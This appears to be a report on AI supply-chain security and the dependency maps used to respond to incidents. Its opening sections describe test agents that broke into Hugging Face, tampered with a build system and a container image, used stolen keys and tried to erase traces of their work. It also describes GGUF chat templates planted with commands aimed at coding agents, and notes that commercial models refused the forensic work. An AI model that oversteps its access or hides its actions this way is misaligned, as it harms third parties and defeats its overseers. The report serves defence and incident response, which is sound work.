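Hugging Face discovered the intrusion when its monitoring software, which uses a language model to triage alerts, connected several warning signs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the agents' last recorded action. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. The claim about models, datasets and applications is the weaker of the two, and the company did not explain how it had checked either. Anyone who had downloaded a model that week had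 to trust the company's findings or compare the file with an older copy.

Hugging Face's staff used language models to go through more than 17,000 logged events and work out what the agents had done. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the access keys involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

The staff had first tried commercial models, whose safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines without sending the stolen keys to another company.

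At this stage neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose model was behind the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while following up an alert in OpenAI's research systems, its staff found Hugging Face access keys among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys and found the account in its own investigation.

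The two companies made this connection eleven days after the first action that Hugging Face could recover. OpenAI could have noticed the danger earlier. On 27 June, an alert led its responders to agents that were probing its internal network during the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

On 27 July, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a fuller account of the damage. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which reports about 17,600 recovered actions. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with their test, and some search records. The company also corrected its first notice, which had said that the agents got in through two flaws that let them run code. One of those flaws had only let them read files.

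Hugging Face's finding about its packages held up, but the agents had come closer to altering them than the first notice suggested. OpenAI reported in August that the agents had changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, submitted the change as a draft, and then set off the automated build system, which ran their code. The change never reached a release. An agent had also found 14 users' access keys in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had permission to write to the site. It might have been able to use those keys to alter some users' models without breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

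METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* used public evidence to describe previously unreported behaviour, including the agents' attempts to remove traces of their work. The 17,600 actions are therefore only those that investigators could recover. The conclusion that the agents altered no public models still rests mainly on Hugging Face's own checks.

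### Malicious model files in November 2026

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 27 November 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün found five malicious models, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times. All five used GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and a chat template, which the software applies to each prompt before passing it to the model.

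Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. The attacker had added a Windows trojan after the weights, in a part of the file that normal software never reads. The trojan would give an outsider control of the computer, but it could not start by itself. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the attacker changed the template on 26 November so that the model would begin every reply with a command to unpack and run the trojan. The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted coding agents. Their templates contained instructions to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

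The download date therefore affects what the owner of a copy needs to check. Copies of the Mir2k models downloaded before 26 November contain the trojan but not the command that starts it. A record of only the model's name would not distinguish them from later copies.

The downloads show only how many copies people may have obtained, although Düzgün's title counts them as victims. One person can download a file several times, and some people never open what they download. The trojan affects a computer only if it runs Windows and a person or an agent runs the command that the model prints.

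All five models were still online on 27 November. Two days later Hugging Face had disabled them, but a copy remained on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) identified the copy by its hash, which matched one Düzgün had published. KIberblick could look up the hash on Ollama without downloading the model.

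The uploader had named the copy qwen3-1.7b-cyber, so a search for the original name could easily have missed it. Searching by hash finds only identical files, so it would also have missed the copy if even one word of the template had been changed.

Hugging Face acted faster in another case the same week. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November the security company JFrog found fake models containing a program that steals passwords and keys. An AI agent had made and uploaded them, and its first test sent its own keys to a public page. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from a real victim. Hugging Face had shown no warning about one of the fake models, even though it had no weights.

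### Compromised software packages

A compromised software package can reach AI systems that have no model or dataset in common. One example is LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a product send requests to many companies' models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. Both contained code that collected passwords and access keys. In the second release, the code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM.

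PyPI blocked both releases the same day. To find out whether they were exposed, organisations had to check which machines had installed either version before the block, including developers' laptops and the servers that build software, regardless of which models their products used.

Nguyen and colleagues mention an earlier attack on the package that developers use to run YOLO models. The attackers changed the package's code for downloading and opening models so that it ran cryptocurrency-mining software first. A developer with a clean YOLO model could still have run the malicious code. A map of only which models came from which would not have shown the attack, because the models had not changed.

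Products often include packages that their developers never chose, because one package requires another. Ma and colleagues traced these chains of requirements for the applications in their collection. Nearly half of the chains were seven packages deep, and the longest was 15 deep. About 49% of the applications relied on at least one package with a known security flaw. A problem in one package can therefore easily end up in products whose developers have never heard of it, though a known flaw does not mean that anyone has attacked the package.

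OpenAI's agents also tampered with a shared software component at the company during the July incident. OpenAI kept local copies of container images for its tests, and the agents replaced the copy of a trusted image with their own version. Any test that requested the image by name could then have received and run that version. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any other job had fetched or run it.

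### The lack of confirmed poisoning

In all these incidents, the confirmed damage or attempted damage involved malicious code, stolen keys or planted instructions. Nobody reported that an attacker had poisoned a training dataset or planted a backdoor in weights that other developers then built on. The two measurement studies contain no clear case either. Nguyen and colleagues compared the warnings for 289 models with the code that used those models, and none of the warnings concerned a backdoor. Ma and colleagues collected 18 dataset problems reported by users, such as loading errors, irrelevant entries and wrong labels, and did not identify any as deliberate poisoning.

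Ma and colleagues refer to poisoning attacks on models such as DeepSeek, which would be a counterexample, but the headline of the news article they cite is about a study that found gaps in DeepSeek's safety. Such gaps are not evidence of poisoning, because a model can produce harmful answers without anyone having tampered with its training.

In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited the weights of a public language model so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's. The demonstration, called PoisonGPT, showed that someone could distribute an altered model through the site. But the company did it as a warning, and it is not a case of an attacker's backdoor spreading into other developers' products.

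The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare. Malicious code contains recognisable commands that a scanner can search for, and a trojan eventually has to contact its owner. A backdoor in the weights leaves neither clue. Nguyen and colleagues' study does not cover poisoned data because its scanner does not check for it. Hugging Face's tampering checks may show that nobody has changed a model since its developer uploaded it, but they cannot rule out that the developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

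## Building a map of which systems share which components

After the LiteLLM and Mir2k attacks, users had to find out which versions they had and when they had downloaded them. A team can answer such questions in minutes with a dependency map that already records versions and dates. Building one begins with a list of systems.

### List the systems and their components

Staff record the owner and purpose of every AI system in use, and the harm it could do if its results were wrong or malicious. The owner should be a named person, because responders may need someone who can quickly approve switching the system off.

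The harm from a compromise depends partly on what the system can do without human approval. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), through which the G7 countries' security agencies issue joint guidance, considered recommending a field for a system's autonomy, which could help in assessing a compromise's impact. It left the field out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy differently. An organisation can still record autonomy for itself, since responders have less time to act if a tool sends letters without review than if it only drafts them.

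The list should include AI features in purchased software, and the laptops and servers on which staff try out models.

Staff then list each system's models, adapters, datasets, document collections, prompts, tools and software packages. An AI bill of materials lists these components for one system. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argues that it must include or accompany a full software bill of materials, the equivalent list for ordinary programs. A list of only models and datasets would not have helped anyone find LiteLLM, because LiteLLM is a software package.

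Components that developers used only while building the system are easy to forget. For example, one model may have written some of the training data and another may have filtered it, although the finished product contains neither model.

### Identify each component by version and hash

Each entry needs the component's exact version and a hash of its files, because the same name may later lead to different files. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed how an attacker could exploit this.

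Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's own name. At the time of the research, anyone could register the name of a deleted account. An attacker could then upload a malicious model under the old model's name and wait for programs that still requested the original.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models to their customers. Both catalogues included models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with code that gave them remote access to the machine running it. The code worked on both services, but on Google's it reached only a container with limited access, while on Microsoft's it gave them a foothold in the customer's cloud environment. They also found thousands of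 open-source projects that used names anyone could register.

The danger is harder to notice when an author has transferred a model to another account than when the author has deleted it. Programs that request a deleted model fail, which gives their owners a chance to notice. After a transfer, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so programs keep working. If the old account is later deleted and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the same programs receive the attacker's model without interruption.

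After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for abandoned models. Those scans don't protect a program that downloads directly from Hugging Face. The researchers advise developers to request a specific commit, which is one saved state of a repository, and to keep a checked copy of important models in their own storage. They also recommend searching source code, including default settings and comments, for model names.

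Staff can request each model name on the map to find those that an attacker could take. An error may mean that the author has deleted the account. A redirect means that the model has moved, so staff should check whether the old account still exists. Both signs disappear once an attacker has taken the name.

The map should record both the commit and the hash. A program can use the commit to fetch a specific version from a particular site, while the hash identifies the same file anywhere, as it did with the renamed malicious model on Ollama. A repository may also contain several versions of a model, so the entry should specify which file is used. For example, the repository for Qwen3-8B in GGUF format has four files, each compressed differently.

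That example comes from OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, which explains how to describe models in CycloneDX, a widely used bill-of-materials format. The guide also shows by accident why names are unreliable. One of its sample bills lists two different datasets under the name "UltraFeed-back dataset", and only their identifiers distinguish them.

Large datasets take longer to hash. One solution is to hash each file separately, put the results in a list, and hash the list. If a file changes, the hash of the list changes, and staff can compare the old and new lists to find the changed file. For private data, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends recording an identifier, version and hash without including the data.

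In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues suggest hashing and signing only a sample of the data for datasets of up to several petabytes. This saves time but could miss a small attack. Suppose staff check a random 1% of a dataset's blocks, and an attacker has altered 250 documents, as many as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. The chance of missing all the altered documents is about 8% (0.99 to the power of 250) if each is in a different block, and 99% if they are all in the same block.

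### Record how each system uses a component

A compromised dataset can do different kinds of damage depending on what developers used it for, so every link in the map needs a label. The last column of the table gives the closest standard label from the *RelationshipType* list in SPDX, another common format for bills of materials.

| Use | Example at the insurer | What a compromise could do | SPDX label |
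|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on | The fraud screen's model learned from the claims archive | Plant a backdoor | trainedOn |
| Started from | The drafting tool's model is a fine-tuned base model | Pass on the base model's backdoor | descendantOf |
| Generated by | The drafting tool wrote letters that staff use as training data | Pass hidden traits to models trained on the letters | generates |
| Filtered by | A model removed unsuitable examples from the archive | Let poisoned examples through | usesTool |
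| Retrieved from | The claims assistant looks up policy documents | Give planted instructions to the running system | dependsOn |
| Evaluated with | Staff chose a model by its score on test claims | Lead staff to choose a worse model or miss a fault | testedOn |

Training datasets, base models, and the models that generate or filter training data are direct dependencies, because they affect a model's weights or training data. A test set is an indirect dependency if it influenced the developers' decisions without entering training. A document collection that the application only searches fits neither group, but the map should still link it to the application.

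Without these labels, an alert about a poisoned test set would list every model tested on it as possibly backdoored. If the test set is widely used, that could be most of the organisation's models.

SPDX has no specific label for filtering or retrieval. Teams that use the general labels "usesTool" and "dependsOn" for these relationships need to agree on how to apply them, or a search will find only some of the links.

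### Record the dates

Responders often know roughly when an attacker altered a component, so dates on the map can narrow their search. The most important is the date when staff copied the component, which showed that the insurer's fraud screen was unaffected. The map also needs the dates when the resulting model was trained and when each system began and stopped using it. For a document collection that changes daily, it needs the period during which the application could search the collection.

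SPDX can attach such dates to a link with its *startTime* field, which records when a relationship takes effect. The G7 guidance has date fields for the system, the model and the bill itself, but no date or version field for datasets. Friedman and Leiserson's list of suggested fields includes one.

Staff should keep old entries when a system changes. If an attack is discovered in June, responders may need to know which components the system was using in April, and they can't find that on a map that shows only current versions.

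### Generate the entries automatically

A map maintained by hand is likely to be out of date by the next release. The training program can write most of the entries itself. When it starts, it can look up the commit each name refers to, hash the files it loads and record the date. When it finishes, it can add the new model's hash. The deployment software can then record which system received the model, and refuse any model without an entry. Safronov and colleagues mention two existing tools, DVC and MLflow, that track how developers made a model.

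The G7 guidance recommends that each bill of materials name the tool that produced it and the stage of development when it was produced. This helps readers judge how far to trust the bill, because one that developers wrote before training lists what they meant to use, while one generated by the training program lists what the program loaded.

Staff should generate a new bill of materials at each release and whenever somebody changes a prompt, connects a document collection or switches to another version of a hosted model. They will still have to enter some facts by hand, such as the owner and the possible harm. The record can also miss work done outside the usual tools, such as when somebody exports letters to a spreadsheet and trains a model on a laptop. Software can recover some of these missing links later.

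### A small map and how to search it

A bill of materials lists what one system contains. After an alert about a component, staff instead need a list of all the systems that use it. The table shows part of the insurer's map, without hashes. It includes a new system, a complaints sorter, which staff trained on letters that the drafting tool generated in May.

| item | use | component | copied_on |
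|---|---|---|---|
| fraud-model-7 | trained on | claims-archive | 2026-01-12 |
| drafting-model-3 | trained on | claims-archive | 2026-04-02 |
| drafting-model-3 | started from | base-model-B | 2026-02-20 |
| letters-may | generated by | drafting-model-3 | 2026-05-31 |
| complaints-model-1 | trained on | letters-may | 2026-06-01 |
| fraud screen | runs | fraud-model-7 | 2026-01-20 |
| drafting tool | runs | drafting-model-3 | 2026-04-15 |
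| complaints sorter | runs | complaints-model-1 | 2026-06-05 |
| claims assistant | runs | base-model-B | 2026-02-20 |

If the insurer stores this table in a database under the name "links", next to a table of systems and their owners, the following query finds every system exposed to the claims archive:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE exposed(item) AS (
  SELECT item FROM links
  WHERE component = 'claims-archive'
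  UNION
  SELECT links.item FROM links
  JOIN exposed ON links.component = exposed.item
)
SELECT systems.name, systems.owner
FROM systems JOIN exposed ON systems.name = exposed.item;
```

The query first finds the two models trained on the archive. It then looks for anything that uses those models, anything that uses those items in turn, and so on until it finds nothing new. The last two lines keep only the finished systems and add their owners.

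The search returns the fraud screen, the drafting tool and the complaints sorter. The team that built the complaints sorter never opened the archive and might have told responders in good faith that they didn't use it. Staff can limit the search to copies made since the start of March by adding `AND copied_on >= '2026-03-01'` to the line that names the archive, which removes the fraud screen from the results.

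### What the formats can express

An organisation can keep its map in any database, but it needs a common format to exchange bills of materials with suppliers and customers. Two such formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as formats for software. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) explains that bills for AI add descriptions of models and their training and test datasets to software bills.

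In CycloneDX, an Ecma International standard, a derived model's entry lists its "ancestors", the models it came from. Each ancestor can have its own bill of materials, so developers don't have to copy its whole history. They can describe a dataset inside the model's entry or as a separate component. The guide recommends separate components for most security purposes. Separate components also make it easier to find every model that used the dataset.

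CycloneDX puts training and evaluation datasets in the same list, so developers must add a note to distinguish them. Its published examples also omit details that responders would need. The guide's example of a fine-tuned Llama model names the model's ancestor but not the commit. In CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, a sample bill for a speech model lists the training data's version as "SNAPSHOT" and includes no hash. A developer who copied either example would produce a valid bill that could not be used to identify the exact file.

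SPDX suits a map because it expresses more about how components relate to one another. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they extended it to AI. But SPDX's AI profile, the part of the format that covers models, requires only two links for each AI package, and both concern licences. A bill of materials could therefore conform to the profile without naming any training data.

The G7 guidance lists about 50 recommended fields, which developers can record in either format. The fields cover the bill itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Several would help responders, including the hashes of models and datasets. However, the guidance includes a model's lineage, meaning the models it came from, as part of a general description. If a developer writes "based on a popular open model" there, a search program cannot trace the model to its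 source.

Safronov and colleagues' Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM) is a research framework that adds digital signatures. It signs a hash of each component and links the training data and code to the resulting weights, and the weights to the running system. SPDX's "trainedOn" and "testedOn" labels record whether developers used a dataset for training or testing, although Safronov and colleagues argue that SPDX cannot do this. TAIBOM's advantage is that the recipient of a bill can check whether the files still match it.

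For most organisations, the best choice is probably the format that their software tools already produce, with added labels for how they use each component. Those starting from nothing will find more of the labels they need in SPDX.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a developer computes its hash and combines it with a private key, a secret number, to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

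A signature does not prove that a file is harmless. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and then signs it, the signature is valid even though the model has a backdoor. A harmful file can also have a valid signature if an attacker steals the private key or alters the file before the developer signs it. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure", but they still say that TAIBOM's hashes can detect data poisoning. The hashes can detect changes made after they were computed, but not poison that was already there.

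The signature on a bill of materials proves even less about the components. The G7 guidance distinguishes a bill's author from the component's producer, and they may be different organisations. When a consultant signs a bill for somebody else's model, the signature shows who wrote the bill and that nobody has altered it, but the bill may still be wrong.

Signatures still help investigators find where a problem began. After the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, for example, people could have checked a recently downloaded model themselves if its developer had signed the file. A valid signature would have made tampering on the site very unlikely, so any problem would most likely have begun with the developer.

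When a signed dataset turns out to be poisoned, someone has to withdraw the signature and warn everyone who relied on it. Safronov and colleagues leave this problem for future research. The dependency map partly solves it, since staff can use the map to find every model trained on that dataset.

### Separate bills or one joint map

A team can produce a separate bill for its system with each release, sign it and give it to customers without revealing anything about other systems. But finding every system that uses a certain dataset then means searching all the bills, and that works only if every team identifies the dataset in the same way. With a joint map, one search finds all those systems, but if staff edit the map separately from the bills, the two will soon be inconsistent.

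It is better to treat the bills as the original records and load each new one into the joint map automatically. The import program should match components by hash where possible, because teams may use different names for the same file. It should also keep any identifiers that don't match so staff can check them.

The organisation should restrict access to the joint map because it would show an intruder which component the most systems share. Responders also need a copy outside the main network in case an attack makes the original unavailable.

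### How far back to go

Tracing every component to its origins would take a lot of work for little benefit, since most chains of fine-tuning are short. A reasonable minimum is to record each model's immediate parent and the base model at the start of the chain. Staff can trace the steps in between for systems that could do serious harm and for components that many systems share.

For datasets, the map should record which part the developers used for each model, because responders have to estimate how many poisoned examples the model received. The map needn't list every example if the training program saves its selection rules and any random numbers it used, since staff can then reconstruct the selection. Safronov and colleagues consider the right level of detail an open question.

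The map should show where its information runs out. A blank parent field could mean that a model has no parent or that nobody looked. CycloneDX lets developers mark a list of components as complete, which separates the two cases. Friedman and Leiserson want bills of materials to record missing information as "known unknowns", including models that were modified in unknown ways.

### Hosted models

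An organisation that rents access to a model cannot hash its weights and usually cannot find out what its maker trained it on. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. As a result, customers often know the least about the histories of the most widely used models.

Customers can still record the provider, the exact model version, the dates of use, and any fine-tuning they ordered, including the data they sent for it. Some providers offer both a dated version, which is easier to trace, and a general name that always points to the latest version. If only the general name is available, the application should log whatever version the provider reports with each answer. The map should list the model's hash and training data as "unknown".

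Customers cannot use these entries to check whether a provider's training data is on a list of poisoned datasets. But if the provider announces a problem with one of its models, they can find every system that used that model and when. Contracts can sometimes require providers to disclose more.

The map should also include the provider itself, because a break-in there could affect all its models. A search for the provider would then find the customer's own systems that use it, along with any purchased products known to use it.

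### Adoption, cost and the risk of paperwork

According to Friedman and Leiserson, the use of AI bills of materials was still at an early stage in June 2026. Several companies sell tools for creating them, at least two open-source projects offer others, and more than one major contractor told Friedman and Leiserson that it was already using them internally. They don't say how many organisations have a working map, and the contractors' statements are weak evidence because these companies hope to win government contracts.

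Ma and colleagues found gaps in public records, especially about datasets, which suggests that a full map of shared components is still far off. Organisations may keep better records privately, but those records will lack anything their suppliers did not document.

Governments are encouraging the practice. In July 2026, US agencies and their foreign partners updated the minimum contents of a software bill of materials. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) says that the new version also covers AI software and that organisations should produce these bills and request them from suppliers. The G7's additional fields for AI are voluntary.

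Friedman and Leiserson expect common requirements to reduce costs, because toolmakers could automate the work, but they give no figures. Recording a hash during training should cost little. Reconstructing the history of existing systems probably costs much more, since staff may have to search old logs and question people who have changed jobs. An organisation with a limited budget could automate records for new systems first, and reconstruct histories only for the existing systems that could do the most harm.

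The main objection is that the bills will become paperwork that companies produce to satisfy buyers and nobody uses. Friedman and Leiserson consider it an advantage that a buyer can easily check whether a bill exists and has the right form, but a supplier could pass that check with a bill that is useless in an emergency. Even a carefully prepared bill can contain errors. For example, CycloneDX's guide gives a model's test score as 58.2 and its confidence interval as 94.28 to 95.72. Both entries are in the correct format, but they can't both be right.

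Long lists of fields make this worse. The list in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) has ten categories and includes installation instructions and architecture diagrams. Responders don't need these to find the systems that share a dataset, though they may help someone installing the model. Friedman and Leiserson similarly object that some fields in the G7's list are too open-ended for organisations to complete consistently, and they propose a list of about twenty fields instead.

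Friedman and Leiserson respond to the paperwork objection by proposing to require a result. A supplier would have to know what its product contains and be able to assess quickly whether a newly discovered problem affects it. As a precedent, they cite the payment card industry's security rules, which Comiter also used as a model. Those rules require companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and its components, but don't prescribe a format. Friedman and Leiserson admit, however, that suppliers may not collect the data if they only have to declare that they meet a vague requirement.

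The objection therefore applies to bills of materials that nobody consults, and requiring more fields will not resolve it. But responders will notice errors in a map they use regularly.

### Test the map with a random component

To test the map, staff can pick a component at random, use the map to find every system that uses it, and check the result against the systems themselves. They should choose some components from the map and others from outside it, such as a model file on a server or a dataset in shared storage, because choosing only from the map would miss any component it omits.

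They should time the whole task, from hearing the component's name to having a list of the systems that use it, with owners who respond. The database search may take only a second, but it doesn't help if only one employee knows how to run it or half the owners have left the company.

Staff then check the list for wrong entries and omissions. They confirm that each listed system uses the component, for example by hashing the model file it has loaded. They look for systems missing from the list by searching other machines for the same hash and checking which accounts have read the dataset. Staff can't tell from a running system what data it was trained on, so for training data they have to compare the map with the logs of the training runs.

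Responders lose some time when the map lists a system by mistake, but a system missing from the map may keep running with a backdoor. Staff should therefore count the two kinds of error separately and correct the process that caused each one. If the drafting tool is missing because someone released it by hand, adding it to the map will not prevent the next omission.

If 20 randomly chosen components all pass, the share with errors could still be as high as 14%, at a 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to below 5% takes about 60 passes in a row. An organisation testing one component a week could reach 60 in just over a year, though changes to its systems in that time make the earlier results less reliable. It may do better to test the most widely shared components more often, since an error there could hide many systems at once.

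## Finding dependencies that nobody recorded

A search of the map can follow only the links people have entered. In the insurer's map, three links lead from the claims archive, through the drafting tool's model and its letters, to the model behind the complaints sorter. If any of these links is absent, the search stops before it reaches the complaints sorter, and the result doesn't show that anything is missing.

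### How a few missing links break many paths

Suppose staff record each link with probability *c*, independently of the others. If a path from a component to a system has *k* links, the chance that the whole path is on the map is *c* to the power *k*. With 90% of links recorded and three links in the path, that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The other 27% of three-link paths are missing at least one link on the map. To keep that share below 5%, staff would have to record more than 98% of links.

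The calculation assumes that all links are equally likely to be on the map, which probably overestimates how many links to datasets are recorded, since developers document those poorly. It also assumes that gaps occur independently. In practice, one team may record everything and another almost nothing, so the gaps cluster in fewer paths. If a path has three links, each recorded 90% of the time, the share of broken paths can range from 10%, if the gaps always occur together, to 30%, if no path has more than one gap.

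The 27% figure is also for a single path. A system connected to the component by two separate three-link paths drops off the list only if both are broken, which happens about 7% of the time. If only one is broken, the system stays on the list, but responders may repair the path they can see and miss the other.

Finding even some of the missing links helps. Finding half of them would raise the recorded share of links from 90% to 95% and reduce the share of three-link paths that are broken from 27% to 14%. Staff can look for missing links in developers' writing about their models and in the models themselves.

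### Reading what developers have published

Developers often disclose what they used, but spread the information over papers, web pages and code. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, describe ModSleuth, a program that uses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to assemble this information. It works in four steps:

1. The program gathers a model's official documents, including papers, model and dataset pages, blog posts and source code, and sorts them into batches by topic.
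2. It copies every mention of a model or dataset exactly as written, then works out which mentions refer to the same thing. A paper may say "Olmo 3 32B" where the code names one particular version.
3. It reads each batch again and creates links, each with a description and a supporting passage. It rejects links without evidence, merges duplicates and sets contradictions aside for review, if necessary by a person.
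4. It repeats the process for each model and dataset it has found, moving further upstream each time.

Adhikesaven and colleagues first tried to trace one model's dependencies by hand, but after many hours they still did not have a reasonably complete graph. They then ran ModSleuth on four well-documented language model releases (Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3), and it found 1,060 links that passed a later check. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the best of four general-purpose AI tools given the task as a single prompt, found 314.

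Almost all of ModSleuth's advantage came from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, which have the most complicated histories. For DR Tulu, ModSleuth found 44 links and GPT-5.5 Pro found 46. A single prompt to a general tool may therefore be enough for a simple model, especially now that stronger tools are available.

The longest chain of dependencies, behind two versions of Olmo 3, had eight links. If each link had a 90% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, 57% of chains that long would be missing at least one link. Most links led outside the developer's organisation, from 75% for Olmo 3 to 82% for DR Tulu, so no developer could have documented its model fully from internal records.

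In a wider count, which includes links found while investigating other models, Adhikesaven and colleagues counted 1,654 verified links. One model's weights came from another's in only 28 of these, while 350 were operations on training data, such as a model writing, filtering or rewriting it. A map that records only which model was fine-tuned from which would miss nearly all of these links.

One of these chains leads to SmolLM3, a small language model from Hugging Face. Its page lists FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, among its training data. According to FineMath's page, a classifier (a model that sorts items into groups) helped select those web pages. According to the classifier's page, its training data was ratings of educational value from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama therefore influenced what SmolLM3 learned, but SmolLM3's page does not mention this influence.

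Adhikesaven and colleagues discuss this chain because Llama's licence restricts using its output to improve other models. The chain could also matter for security. If an attacker had planted a backdoor that made Llama give high ratings to pages containing a certain phrase, the classifier might have learned the same preference and let the attacker's pages into FineMath. Someone investigating SmolLM3 would have had to read three pages in the right order to suspect Llama.

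Other links appear only in code. In ModSleuth's full graph of 9,112 links, 23.5% had evidence only in training code and scripts, while 7.3% had evidence only on Hugging Face pages. For example, the dataset names in one of Olmo 3's training scripts reveal which models wrote the data. An organisation could have a similar program read its own scripts, logs and data-preparation code, and would probably find links not recorded in a bill of materials. The program should have no permission to change anything, because a document it reads may contain planted instructions.

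This kind of evidence still needs interpretation. ModSleuth linked DR Tulu to Claude Sonnet 3.7 because the software that produced some of DR Tulu's training data uses that model by default. A default setting is weaker evidence than a log showing which model ran. Published data can also change after training. The developers of Olmo 3 replaced some documents in a public copy of its training data with a removal notice, so a hash of the current copy would not match a hash of the data used to train the model.

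ModSleuth finds only the links that developers declare, so it cannot find a dataset that nobody mentioned, and a supplier who lies about a model's origins could mislead it. A model may show few links because its developer disclosed little. Nobody has a complete graph to compare the results with, so the share of links that ModSleuth missed is unknown. The four test cases are also unusually well documented.

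The check on the links is also weaker than "verified" suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the 1,060 links by reading the cited evidence and searching the web for more. Claude also found the links, so the same misunderstanding could affect both stages, as Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge. Staff who rely on such a link to clear or shut down an important system should read the supporting passage themselves.

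### Comparing weights

When records are missing or unreliable, a model's weights may show which model it was derived from. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so two models that started separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they learned from the same data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to hide their origin.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculating elements whose order is arbitrary. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, without using any unit twice. In related models, the first unit usually pairs with the first, the second with the second, and so on. In unrelated models, the pairs are in random order. The test measures the agreement as a rank correlation:

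*r* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*h* × (*h*² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of units in the layer, and *d* is the difference between the positions of two paired units. The result is 1 if every unit is paired with the unit in the same position, and close to 0 if the order is random. The test converts this result into a p-value, which is the probability of agreement at least that strong between unrelated models. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

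Zhu and colleagues tried the test on the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same design. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, was Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens. Users can set the rate of false alarms by choosing a p-value cutoff. A cutoff of one in a million should give about one false alarm per million unrelated pairs, if both models in each pair have the same design and their developers trained them in the usual way.

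Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat this version by shuffling the model's hidden units, which leaves its answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version. It pairs the hidden units of the two models twice, using two measurements that any shuffle must reorder in the same way, and checks whether the pairings match. This version also works on models with different designs, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B its developers had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It still recognised a model after the researchers retrained single layers from scratch. Unlike the first version, it doesn't guarantee an exact rate of false alarms, although its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were close to what a valid test would give.

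Simpler measures of similarity are less dependable. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared six methods on up to 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, treating a similarity of 0.5 or more as a sign of common ancestry:

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 100% |
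| ICS | Combinations of weights that survive shuffling | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal activity | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Internal activity | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP, the researchers' own method | How internal activity changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

REEF would have wrongly identified every unrelated pair of models as related. Models trained on similar text develop similar internal activity even when they are unrelated, and the usual formula for measuring this similarity overstates it when it uses few test inputs. A higher threshold would help some of these methods, particularly AttnDiff, whose average score was 0.99 for related pairs and 0.75 for unrelated ones. REEF's scores for the two groups overlap, so no threshold would separate them completely.

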